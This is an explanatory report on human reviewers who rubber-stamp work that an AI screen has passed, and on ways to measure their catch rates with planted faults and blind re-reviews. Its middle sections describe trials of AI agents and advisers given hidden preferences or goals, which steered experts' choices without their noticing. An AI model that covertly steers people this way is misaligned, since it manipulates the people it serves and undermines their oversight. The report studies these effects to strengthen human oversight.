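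Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. For each capacity, the table shows the share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer so that the fewest dangerous ones get through.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the reviewer sees everything |
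|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer stops more dangerous actions when shown fewer actions overall. But the reviewer is simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Turan chose the capacities and the rate of decline, and one person decided which actions counted as dangerous. When three AI personas labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately. One called 87 actions safe and another only 45.

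The benefit also depends on how well the guard can tell which actions are less risky. The catch rate of Turan's reviewer never falls below 20%, so each extra review still stops some faults on average, and skipping items at random can only let more through. In the running example, each of the ten reviewers gets about 189 items a day. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who starts fresh each morning would catch about 49% of the day's faults by reviewing all 189 items. Stopping after 50 would catch only 26%, even though the reviewer would miss nothing in those 50. An organisation that wants to protect its reviewers' attention by sending them fewer items therefore needs a way to identify the safer ones, and a screen that only passes or rejects items doesn't provide it.

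The real testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when Turan's simulated reviewer would have caught them all. They did even worse as sessions went on, which supports the idea that checking gets worse with volume. But the trial also suggests that a lighter workload alone would not have made those testers reliable.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

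The best-documented case of people signing decisions too fast to have read them comes from health insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") at the American insurer Cigna, in which doctors signed denials that a computer had already proposed. The doctors were confirming adverse findings, so the case is not evidence about how people respond when a screen flags nothing. It does show that people can give a required signature without checking the decision when their organisation arranges the work so that they have no time to check.

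Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. A computer compared claims with this list, marked for denial those that didn't match, and sent them to Cigna's medical directors, the company doctors who review claims. The doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did this without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

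Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even at one minute per claim, that would have taken more than 2,000 hours, and there are only 1,416 hours in those two months. Cigna could see the pace because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

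The economics follow the break-even rule, with the company counting only its own costs. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for cheap tests had been less expensive than denying them. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. At roughly $135 saved per denial, an ordinary review would probably have cost more than it saved, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors' review cost almost nothing.

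Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, which weakens the case for relying on appeals to correct wrong rejections. One patient who did appeal, himself a doctor, had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test. His internal appeal failed. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna said PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". ProPublica had described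 it as an algorithm, but the checks ProPublica reported amount to comparing codes with a list, which is far simpler than what a modern AI evaluator does.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their insurance plan required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its use of PxDx met this requirement because doctors controlled the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument at the end of March 2025. He read the plan's plain language as not allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

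The ruling only partly favored the patients. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, though the plaintiffs could amend them. Three plaintiffs also lacked standing to sue over PxDx, because Cigna gave evidence that the system had not denied their claims and they offered nothing to contradict it. Drozd was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the ruling addressed whether the patients' allegations were good enough to proceed and did not establish how Cigna's doctors had actually worked.

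In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were also giving evidence for a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The two sides proposed March 2027 as the deadline for the last written arguments on whether the California case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

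## What approval rates, review times and written reasons reveal

Cigna's review times looked damning because nobody can check a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Most sign-off records are less clear. They typically contain a decision, the time it took and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and a careful reviewer's entries can look much the same as those of someone who signs off without checking.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

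In the running example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the items that pass the screen. Reviewers who never reject sound work therefore all have approval rates between 99.5% and 100%, the rate for someone who approves everything, and any difference between them comes from a handful of rejections.

Suppose a reviewer has approved 500 items in a row, which takes about two and a half weeks at 40 items a day. A reviewer who checks nothing always produces this record, but one who catches half the faults will also produce it about 27% of the time:

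chance of no rejections = (1 − fault rate after the screen × catch rate after the screen)^items = (1 − 0.0053 × 0.5)^500 ≈ 27%

A perfect reviewer would have a 7% chance of approving all 500 items. The formula assumes that faults arrive at random and that the reviewer never rejects a sound item. If a manager initially thought all three kinds of reviewer equally likely, the 500 approvals would raise the chance that this one is useless from 33% to 75%. That is a good reason to look closer, but there is still a one-in-four chance that the reviewer catches faults.

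A better screen makes the approval rate even harder to interpret.

| Faulty items among those reviewed | Approval rate of a perfect reviewer | Chance that a reviewer who catches half the faults rejects nothing in 500 items | Approvals in a row before that chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no screen) | 95% | Almost zero | About 120 |
| 0.53% (screen catches 90%) | 99.5% | 27% | About 1,130 |
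| 0.053% (screen catches 99%) | 99.95% | 88% | About 11,300 |

An approval rate means little without an estimate of the fault rate after the AI screen, for the same kind of work and the same period. A manager who knows only that 5% of submissions are faulty before the screen might expect a good reviewer to reject about 5% of items, and would wrongly accuse a perfect reviewer of negligence, because the screen has already removed some of the faulty items. The estimate also can't be based on the reviewer's own rejections, because a reviewer who catches nothing makes the fault rate look like zero.

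Someone else has to examine a random sample of the items the screen passed. Even a fairly large sample gives only a rough figure. If they find three faults in 500 items, the true fault rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

With that estimate, the approval rate at least sets a ceiling on how well the reviewer is doing:

highest possible catch rate = share of items rejected ÷ fault rate after the screen

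A reviewer who approves 99.9% of the 9,455 items rejects nine or ten of them. If 50 items were faulty, this reviewer caught at most a fifth of them, even if every rejection was right. If only nine or ten were faulty, the reviewer may have caught them all. An approval rate can sometimes show that a reviewer misses most faults, but it can never show that a reviewer catches them, because the rejected items may have been sound. Anthropic's approval figures for Claude Code's permission prompts have the same limitation.

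### Other signs in routine records

Several other patterns can make a manager suspect rubber-stamping, and a careful reviewer could produce any of them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Long or difficult items take no longer than short or easy ones | The extra length is standard text, or the reviewer reads long items outside the system | Whether the pattern remains after removing standard text |
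| Approvals come in bursts | The reviewer reads all morning and enters the decisions together, or the items are related | When the reviewer first opened each item |
| The reviewer rejects only items on which the AI left a comment | The AI comments on most of the doubtful items | Whether faults later turn up in items without comments |
| Written reasons are identical | The organisation supplies a template, or most sound items are sound for the same reason | Whether rejections have specific reasons |
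| All reviewers have the same approval rate | Faults are too rare for differences to show | How the reviewers judge the same set of items |
| Faults come to light in approved work | Even a good reviewer misses some | Whether the fault was visible at the time of the review |

Review times are more useful for ruling out a full check than for confirming one. If a reviewer had an item open for less time than anyone would need to read it, and had no other copy, the reviewer didn't read all of it. A long review time shows only that the item stayed open.

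The pattern of rejections can mislead because there are so few of them. Suppose the screen attaches minor comments to some of the items it passes, and 40 of the 50 faults it misses are in those items. A reviewer who catches half the faults, whether or not the item has a comment, would reject about 20 items with comments and five without. Over 1,000 items, or five weeks' work, this reviewer would have a 59% chance of rejecting none of the items without comments. Comparisons between reviewers have the same problem. Two reviewers who each catch half the faults would each reject an average of 1.3 items in 500, so one could easily reject none and the other three.

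Organisations usually learn of only some of the faults that reviewers let through, so faults that come to light later can mislead, even though they seem like better evidence. If an organisation hears about one in five of the faults that get through, a reviewer who catches half of the 50 will have 25 correct rejections and about five known misses. That gives an apparent catch rate of 83% (25 out of 30), but the true rate is 50%. A reviewer who rubber-stamped all 50 would have about ten known misses, and chance could hide the difference between five and ten.

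One cause can produce several signs of rubber-stamping, so finding them together is less conclusive than it seems. A reviewer with too many items will probably work quickly, approve in batches and paste in the same reason each time. A manager who finds all three has good evidence of a heavy workload but still doesn't know how many faults the reviewer catches.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

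The largest study of such records comes from American courts and involves no AI. American police often need a judge's approval, called a warrant, before they search a home or someone's private data. An officer sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether it gives probable cause for the search. Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study about 33,500 applications to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

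Half the reviews took 183 seconds or less, and 3,684, more than a tenth of the total, took a minute or less. A person reading 250 words a minute would read about 760 words in 183 seconds. Judges probably spent less time reading than the recorded times, because the clock also ran while they edited the warrant or did something else with the application open.

The length of an application had no meaningful correlation with the time a judge spent on it. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several innocent explanations by comparing different types of crime, removing standard wording, and leaving out applications that were nearly identical to earlier ones or that a judge had already turned down. The results stayed largely the same. They infer that judges often approved applications without reading them carefully, without reading them in full, or both.

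Judges eventually approved 98% of the applications, but only a little over 93% on first submission. Of those not approved at first, officers had withdrawn some and judges had rejected the rest. Anyone who looked only at the final figure would miss most of these. Similarly, if a reviewer at a sign-off step sends back a faulty item and the author fixes it, the item can end up recorded as an approval even though the reviewer caught the fault. An organisation should therefore record the first decision on each item separately.

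The study has no figure for how many applications the judges should have approved, because the state had not kept the text of those that failed, and de Figueiredo and colleagues could not assess all the rest. A high approval rate might be right if officers applied only when they had a strong case, and in some districts a prosecutor often looked at the application first. Tech Policy Press' *electronic warrants undermine our rights* argues that the trouble of applying in person used to discourage police from making weak requests, and that electronic systems have removed much of that trouble. If so, a high approval rate is harder to excuse now than before. Quick reviews are not new, though. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median review time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

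De Figueiredo and colleagues found better evidence of mistakes by reading a random sample of approved warrants, which included cases where the review had clearly failed. They also discuss the police killing of Breonna Taylor in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2020. According to press reports, the judge who approved the search of Taylor's home signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. That speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, because related applications can share much of their text. But the application for Taylor's home contained little or no evidence of the danger that would justify entering without warning, which a careful reader could have noticed.

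De Figueiredo and colleagues blame the law and the institutions in which judges work rather than poor judging. Replacing the judges would not change their duties. Most judges in the study reviewed search warrants during what they informally called "Signing Week", when they also dealt with arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, sometimes late at night.

### Polish clerks who rarely changed the computer's category

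The share of a computer's verdicts that human reviewers leave unchanged is equivalent to an approval rate. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The program then proposed a category, which the clerk could change.

Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz described Poland's system for profiling unemployed people in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Clerks changed the category the system assigned in fewer than one case in 100. They reportedly had little time for each case and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

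The low rate of changes would be reassuring if the program had been right more than 99% of the time, but nobody could check this without an agreed list of correct categories. The rate may also understate the clerks' influence, because they entered the answers themselves and could have steered the result beforehand. The clerks' reported reasons for not making changes are more revealing than the rate. If overruling a program takes time and needs a justification while agreeing takes neither, people have a reason to agree even when they have doubts.

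The clerks saw an explicit category for every person, so they were not relying on a screen's silence.

### What code-review records can show

Software teams keep detailed records of who approved each change and when, which may help reveal rubber-stamping after an AI review. However, no sound study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many faults people catch in code that an AI reviewer has already passed. Anthropic's figures are counts of comments, and Yang and colleagues studied only changes to AI instruction files, many of which may have needed little discussion.

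Other research suggests why such approvals might be quick. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the skills they need to do it. However, theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how many faults developers miss by taking those shortcuts.

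Fewer approvals can also mean that people are supervising differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in a study of millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Someone who counted only their approvals would conclude that these users had become careless, even though their interruptions might suggest they had become more careful.

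A software team could learn more from its records if it saved the AI's verdict as it stood when a person approved each change, and later linked each bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. The team could then count the bugs that both the AI and the person missed, though only those it later found.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Some organisations ask reviewers to explain their decisions in writing, but a randomised trial published in October 2026 suggests that such explanations can hide an AI's influence. In the trial, described by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, 50 professionals analysed data with the help of Claude Code and recommended a policy. All had experience in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Anthropic ran the trial to find out whether experts still make the important decisions when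 they hand work to an AI agent, as it explains in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026).

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or close it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices, each of which could move the estimate by several percentage points. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives the results for each choice.

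| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By how much they changed after joining, or by their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

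For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

Across the four choices, the analysts chose the option their agent preferred 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts whose agent favoured an option were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than those whose agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

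Much of this may have been deference by people who had no strong view. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Going along with a reasonable suggestion on a close question is defensible, especially when there is other work to do.

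But the agent also changed some analysts' minds. 新智元 reports 38 cases in which an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6% where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

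The agent's influence was much less visible in the final recommendation. A coin flip also decided which recommendation the agent would favour. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it, but the difference was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A supervisor who asked only whether the agent had influenced the final recommendation would have missed most of its effect.

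### Deference is not the same as error

Both options in each of the four choices were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent weren't making a mistake. The trial shows that they deferred, but not that deferring made their work worse. It also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because there were no faults for the analysts to catch.

The analysts may have done better work with the agent. Eleven other people did the same task without AI, and six of them made serious errors in their method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Participants chose whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and the group without AI was small. Still, an organisation that banned AI assistance in response to the trial could end up with more errors.

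Other studies do show people accepting worse work or advice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test as a result. A manager who judged these people by how much they completed would have favoured those whose solutions were more likely to be invalid.

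### Why reviewers' own accounts are weak evidence

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts could not look back at their conversation with the agent, but they remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% ever mentioned the agent. When asked about the final recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's.

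The analysts may not have been hiding anything, since the questions asked for their reasons but not where those reasons came from. Some of the shared arguments may also have been obvious ones that the analysts would have used without help. That makes written explanations even harder to interpret, because a supervisor might see the same competent argument whether the analyst had thought the question through alone or accepted the agent's suggestion.

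Analysts who followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who departed from its preference at least once, with average self-ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100. Nobody guessed that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance, according to KIberblick. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed how much analysts deferred to the agent. The trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

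Asking people how much they relied on an AI may not help much. Turner argues from the trial that their answers would give an incomplete picture of the AI's influence, and an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues suggests the same. Its 233 participants rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called one misleading adviser helpful and 79% the other, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The slightly lower ratings for the misleading advisers carried some information, but far too little to identify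 which advisers were misleading.

The analysts' trial was limited to one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. They also told the agent to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent might do so less persistently.

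Even without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same set of five options in 91% of runs. If ten reviewers used that agent and all reached the same conclusion, their agreement might reflect the model's tendencies more than ten separate judgements. Identical decisions across a team are therefore hard to interpret, even if each reviewer writes a different explanation.

The agent in the trial also argued its case openly, whereas an AI screen that makes no comments gives reviewers no arguments to repeat. The result is most relevant when reviewers can see an AI's comments or use an AI to help write their reasons. In those cases, a written reason is more useful if it includes something another person can verify, such as a test the reviewer ran and its result. A statement that the work "appears sound and well supported" could come from the reviewer or the AI, and it gives a supervisor nothing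 to check.

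## Testing reviewers with planted faults and blind second reviews

An organisation can measure the share of faults that reviewers catch after the AI screen by planting known faults among the real items, or by having someone review a sample of approved items again. Sign-off records don't show this catch rate. If it is low, an experiment can show how much of the problem comes from reviewers seeing that the screen flagged nothing.

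| Method | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | The catch rate after the screen | Covers only the kinds of fault that someone plants |
| Blind second review | The faults that remain in approved work | Needs a large sample, because faults are rare |
| Withholding the screen's result | The effect of silence on reviewers | Needs more plants than a simple test |

### How to plant faults

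Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of its trial, and an organisation can do something similar in its everyday work:

1. Collect real faults that the screen passed, from incidents, complaints and second reviews. If there are too few, take faults from before the screen existed or write new ones modelled on known misses. Run these through the current screen and keep only the ones it passes. A screen that catches 90% of faults will pass about 60 of every 600.
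2. Disguise each fault as an ordinary item, with a plausible author, history and paperwork. Remove anything that a reviewer might remember from the original incident.
3. Insert the plants at random times and send them to reviewers at random. If a manager picks the moments, reviewers may learn the pattern.
4. Record the first decision on each plant, the reason for any rejection, the time, and how many items the reviewer had already handled that day. A reviewer who rejects a plant for a trivial flaw without noticing the planted fault hasn't caught it.
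5. Withdraw each plant before it takes effect. The release system should block plants automatically, using a list that reviewers can't see, and someone should test the block before the first plant goes in. If the plant is an altered copy of a real item, a different reviewer should check the original.

Making a planted case look real takes work. The World Economic Forum (2014) describes an experiment that sent 204 mock passengers through airport security to compare two ways of picking out suspicious travellers. A week beforehand, each mock passenger received a valid ticket, an itinerary and a cover story, and the researchers created a record in the airline's database.

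The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, plants mock cases among its real ones. By December 2015, according to a statement from the laboratory, analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether they were doing real casework or being tested (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). Case managers handle communication between the analysts and whoever requests a test, and *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls such a system necessary for blind testing. Without it, an analyst could ask the police about a case and discover that it didn't exist. Reviewers who normally message authors with questions could discover that an item was planted in the same way, so someone has to be ready to answer as the author. Houston's analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 blind cases that the laboratory completed between 2015 and 2018.

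Houston's blind quality control program also includes sound items, meaning ones with no planted fault. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 blind cases, 89 of which were negative samples. At a sign-off step, planting sound items helps check whether reviewers can tell planted items from ordinary work. If reviewers reject the planted sound items more often than ordinary sound items, they have probably noticed something odd about the planted ones.

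### Why the screen has to pass the plants

Planting faults that the screen has already rejected measures how well reviewers catch faults that would normally never reach them. An organisation may be tempted to use these faults because it has plenty of them.

In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, the screen caught 390 easy faults and 60 hard ones. The reviewer would catch 70% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones, so a test using planted faults drawn from those 450 would give a catch rate of about 63%. The same reviewer catches 30% of the 50 faults that the screen missed, so the organisation would believe that its reviewers catch about twice as many of those faults as they do.

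Faults that the screen catches are still useful for checking whether reviewers could take over if the screen failed. The organisation should report that result separately.

Planted faults that pass the AI screen may still differ from the faults it misses in real work. Faults collected from incidents are ones somebody eventually noticed, and faults that people write tend to be the kinds they already worry about. The measured catch rate applies only to the mix of planted faults used, so the organisation should revise the mix as second reviews find other kinds.

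### How many plants to use

The margin of error for a measured catch rate is roughly:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of plants)

If reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted faults, the catch rate is 50%, give or take 13 percentage points. The formula for this margin of error doesn't work if they catch none. But reviewers who catch 5% of faults would miss all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), so if reviewers catch none, their true catch rate is probably below 5%.

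| Plants | Margin of error if reviewers catch half | Likely upper limit if reviewers catch none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 14% |
| 60 | 13 points | 5% |
| 200 | 7 points | 1.5% |

In these figures, each planted fault counts as a separate test, but the organisation learns much less from sixty variations on six basic faults than from sixty different faults.

To interpret a low catch rate, testers also need to know how often reviewers reject sound items. Reviewers who catch five of 60 planted faults, or 8%, may be adding something if they reject 0.5% of sound items, but they are rubber-stamping if they reject 8% of sound items too.

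Sixty planted faults are enough to test a team but not its individual members. Ten reviewers would get only six each. If every reviewer had a 50% chance of catching each fault, about one of the ten would still catch at most one, and about one would catch five or six. A manager who retrained the first and praised the second would be responding to chance.

Planting faults also makes faults more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers might do better than usual during the test. In the running example, adding 60 planted faults to one week's work would raise the number of faults from 50 to 110 and the fault rate from 0.53% to 1.16%. Spreading them over ten similar weeks, at six a week, would raise the rate only to 0.59%, but the results would take ten weeks. If the organisation intends to keep planting faults permanently, the higher rate isn't a problem,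 because reviewers will go on working under it.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long planted faults on a large scale. Threat image projection software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for between 1% and 4% of bags. When the officer reading the images presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the officer checks the image of the bag again with the projected threat removed.

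The software records each officer's catch rate, the share of projected threats that the officer finds. EU rules require extra training for officers whose rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise officers based on their catch rates.

Officers who scored better on projected threats were also better at finding real prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The study compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item.

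But the officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that an officer who finds 90% of projected threats would find 90% of real ones. The same caution applies to tests of a sign-off step, where reviewers may well catch a higher share of planted faults than of real ones.

Comparing individual officers took about 100 plants per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. This is good enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took between 159 and 324 plants per officer. A team of ten reviewers would need 1,000 plants to reach 100 each, which would take more than three years at six a week.

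Planted faults can also show when reviewers' attention fails. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport officers with a high workload. Their detection of projected threats dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell at an increasing rate. With enough planted faults, an organisation could check for a similar decline among its reviewers and use it to decide when they need a break.

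It is less certain that projected threats make officers better at finding real ones. In theory they should, because threats become less rare and officers get regular feedback. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon call the technique highly effective at improving vigilance and detection in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection*. Buser's data can't confirm this, because every officer in the study worked with projected threats. The officers' average score rose over the four years, but they may have learned to recognize the images. The airport used two sets of about 1,000 images, showing each object from four angles, and replaced at least 10% a year. An officer saw an average of 345 projected threats every six months, enough to see a typical object more than once a year.

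The immediate feedback also has a drawback. Buser and colleagues point out that officers who see threats only when the software projects them may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn that its suspicious object was not projected. Reviewers at a sign-off step should not learn whether an item was planted until their decision on it is final.

### Plants that look artificial

Some projected threats look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 images from an airport. The officers judged that 34% contained a visual error, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

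If officers were finding threats by spotting these errors, their scores would be a poor measure of how well they find real threats. To measure the effect, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other officers search the same images. Threats that lined up badly with the objects around them were easier to find, but without this error the overall detection rate would have been only about one percentage point lower. Leaving out images of bags with little clutter lowered the rate by about ten points.

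An organisation may therefore worry too much about whether its planted faults look authentic and too little about where it puts them. The same fault is much easier to find in a two-line change to a program than in a 2,000-line one. Planted faults should go into items as long and complicated as those in which the AI screen has missed real faults.

Planted faults can also become too easy over time. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The same rule would suit a sign-off step, provided the organisation doesn't treat catch rates from before and after the change as comparable.

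### How to run a blind second review

A second review finds faults that nobody thought to plant. It should work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of approved items. Neither the reviewers nor their managers should choose them.
2. Remove the screen's result, the first reviewer's decision and any written reasons. Mix in some rejected items, so that the second reviewer can't assume that someone has approved everything in the pile.
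3. Give the second reviewer enough time for a full check and access to all the evidence that the first reviewer had.
4. Send disagreements to a third person, who sees both sets of reasons without knowing which came first.
5. Count the approved items with confirmed faults, and stop or repair them where possible.

The Houston laboratory uses blind second reviews in its firearms section, where a second analyst examines evidence without knowing what the first one found. If a second reviewer of AI-screened work knew that the screen and a colleague had both passed an item, they would have two reasons to check it less carefully.

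The sample gives an estimate of the faults that remain:

faults remaining = faults found in the sample × (items approved ÷ items in the sample) ÷ second reviewers' catch rate

Suppose the reviewers in the running example catch 20 of the 50 faults that reach them and approve 9,435 items, 30 of them faulty. A sample of 500 approved items would contain no faults about 20% of the time. Finding none would still be compatible with about 56 faults among the approved items, more than the 50 that reached the reviewers, so a small clean sample is no evidence against rubber-stamping.

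In a sample of 2,000 items, second reviewers who catch 80% of faults would find about five. The formula gives about 30 remaining faults (5 × 4.72 ÷ 0.8), with a likely range of roughly 10 to 70. Since the first reviewers caught 20, their estimated catch rate would be 40%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 68%. At ten minutes an item, the second review would take 333 hours, or nearly a full week for ten people. Reviewing sixty planted faults at the same pace would take ten hours and measure the catch rate to within about 12 percentage points.

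Measuring the reviewers therefore takes less work with planted faults, but second reviews are better for finding faults that both the reviewers and the screen miss. The 80% in the formula also has to be estimated, and the easiest way is to plant known faults among the second reviewers' items.

### Hiding the screen's result

A low catch rate alone doesn't show why reviewers missed the faults. They may be relying on the fact that the AI screen raised no flag, or they may be short of time, out of practice or facing very hard faults. To isolate the effect of the missing flag, the organisation has to vary what reviewers know about the screen and keep everything else the same.

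For a limited period, the organisation can randomly label half of each reviewer's items "no objection from the screen" and the other half "screening result withheld", while the screen still examines every item. Each planted fault should go to at least two reviewers, one under each label, so that the difficulty of the fault can't explain a difference in how often reviewers catch it under the two labels.

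If every withheld item has passed the screen, reviewers will quickly work out that "withheld" means "passed". The withheld half must therefore include some items that the screen rejected, and the organisation must still stop those items whatever the reviewer decides. Because these items are mostly faulty, adding one per hundred would raise the fault rate in the withheld half from about 0.5% to 1.4%, which might make reviewers more alert there. Adding a similar number of extra planted faults to the other half would even out the fault rates.

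effect of silence = catch rate with the result withheld − catch rate with "no objection" shown

Detecting a difference between two catch rates takes more planted faults than measuring a single rate. If reviewers catch 50% of faults when the AI's result is withheld and 30% when they see "no objection", the organisation needs about 90 decisions on planted faults in each condition to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates are 50% and 40%, it needs about 385 in each.

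The organisation should also compare wrong rejections under the two labels, since a somewhat lower catch rate is acceptable if wrong rejections fall too. If the catch rate is about 15% under both labels, hiding the result permanently won't help much, and the low rate is probably due to the workload, the rarity of faults or the reviewers' skills.

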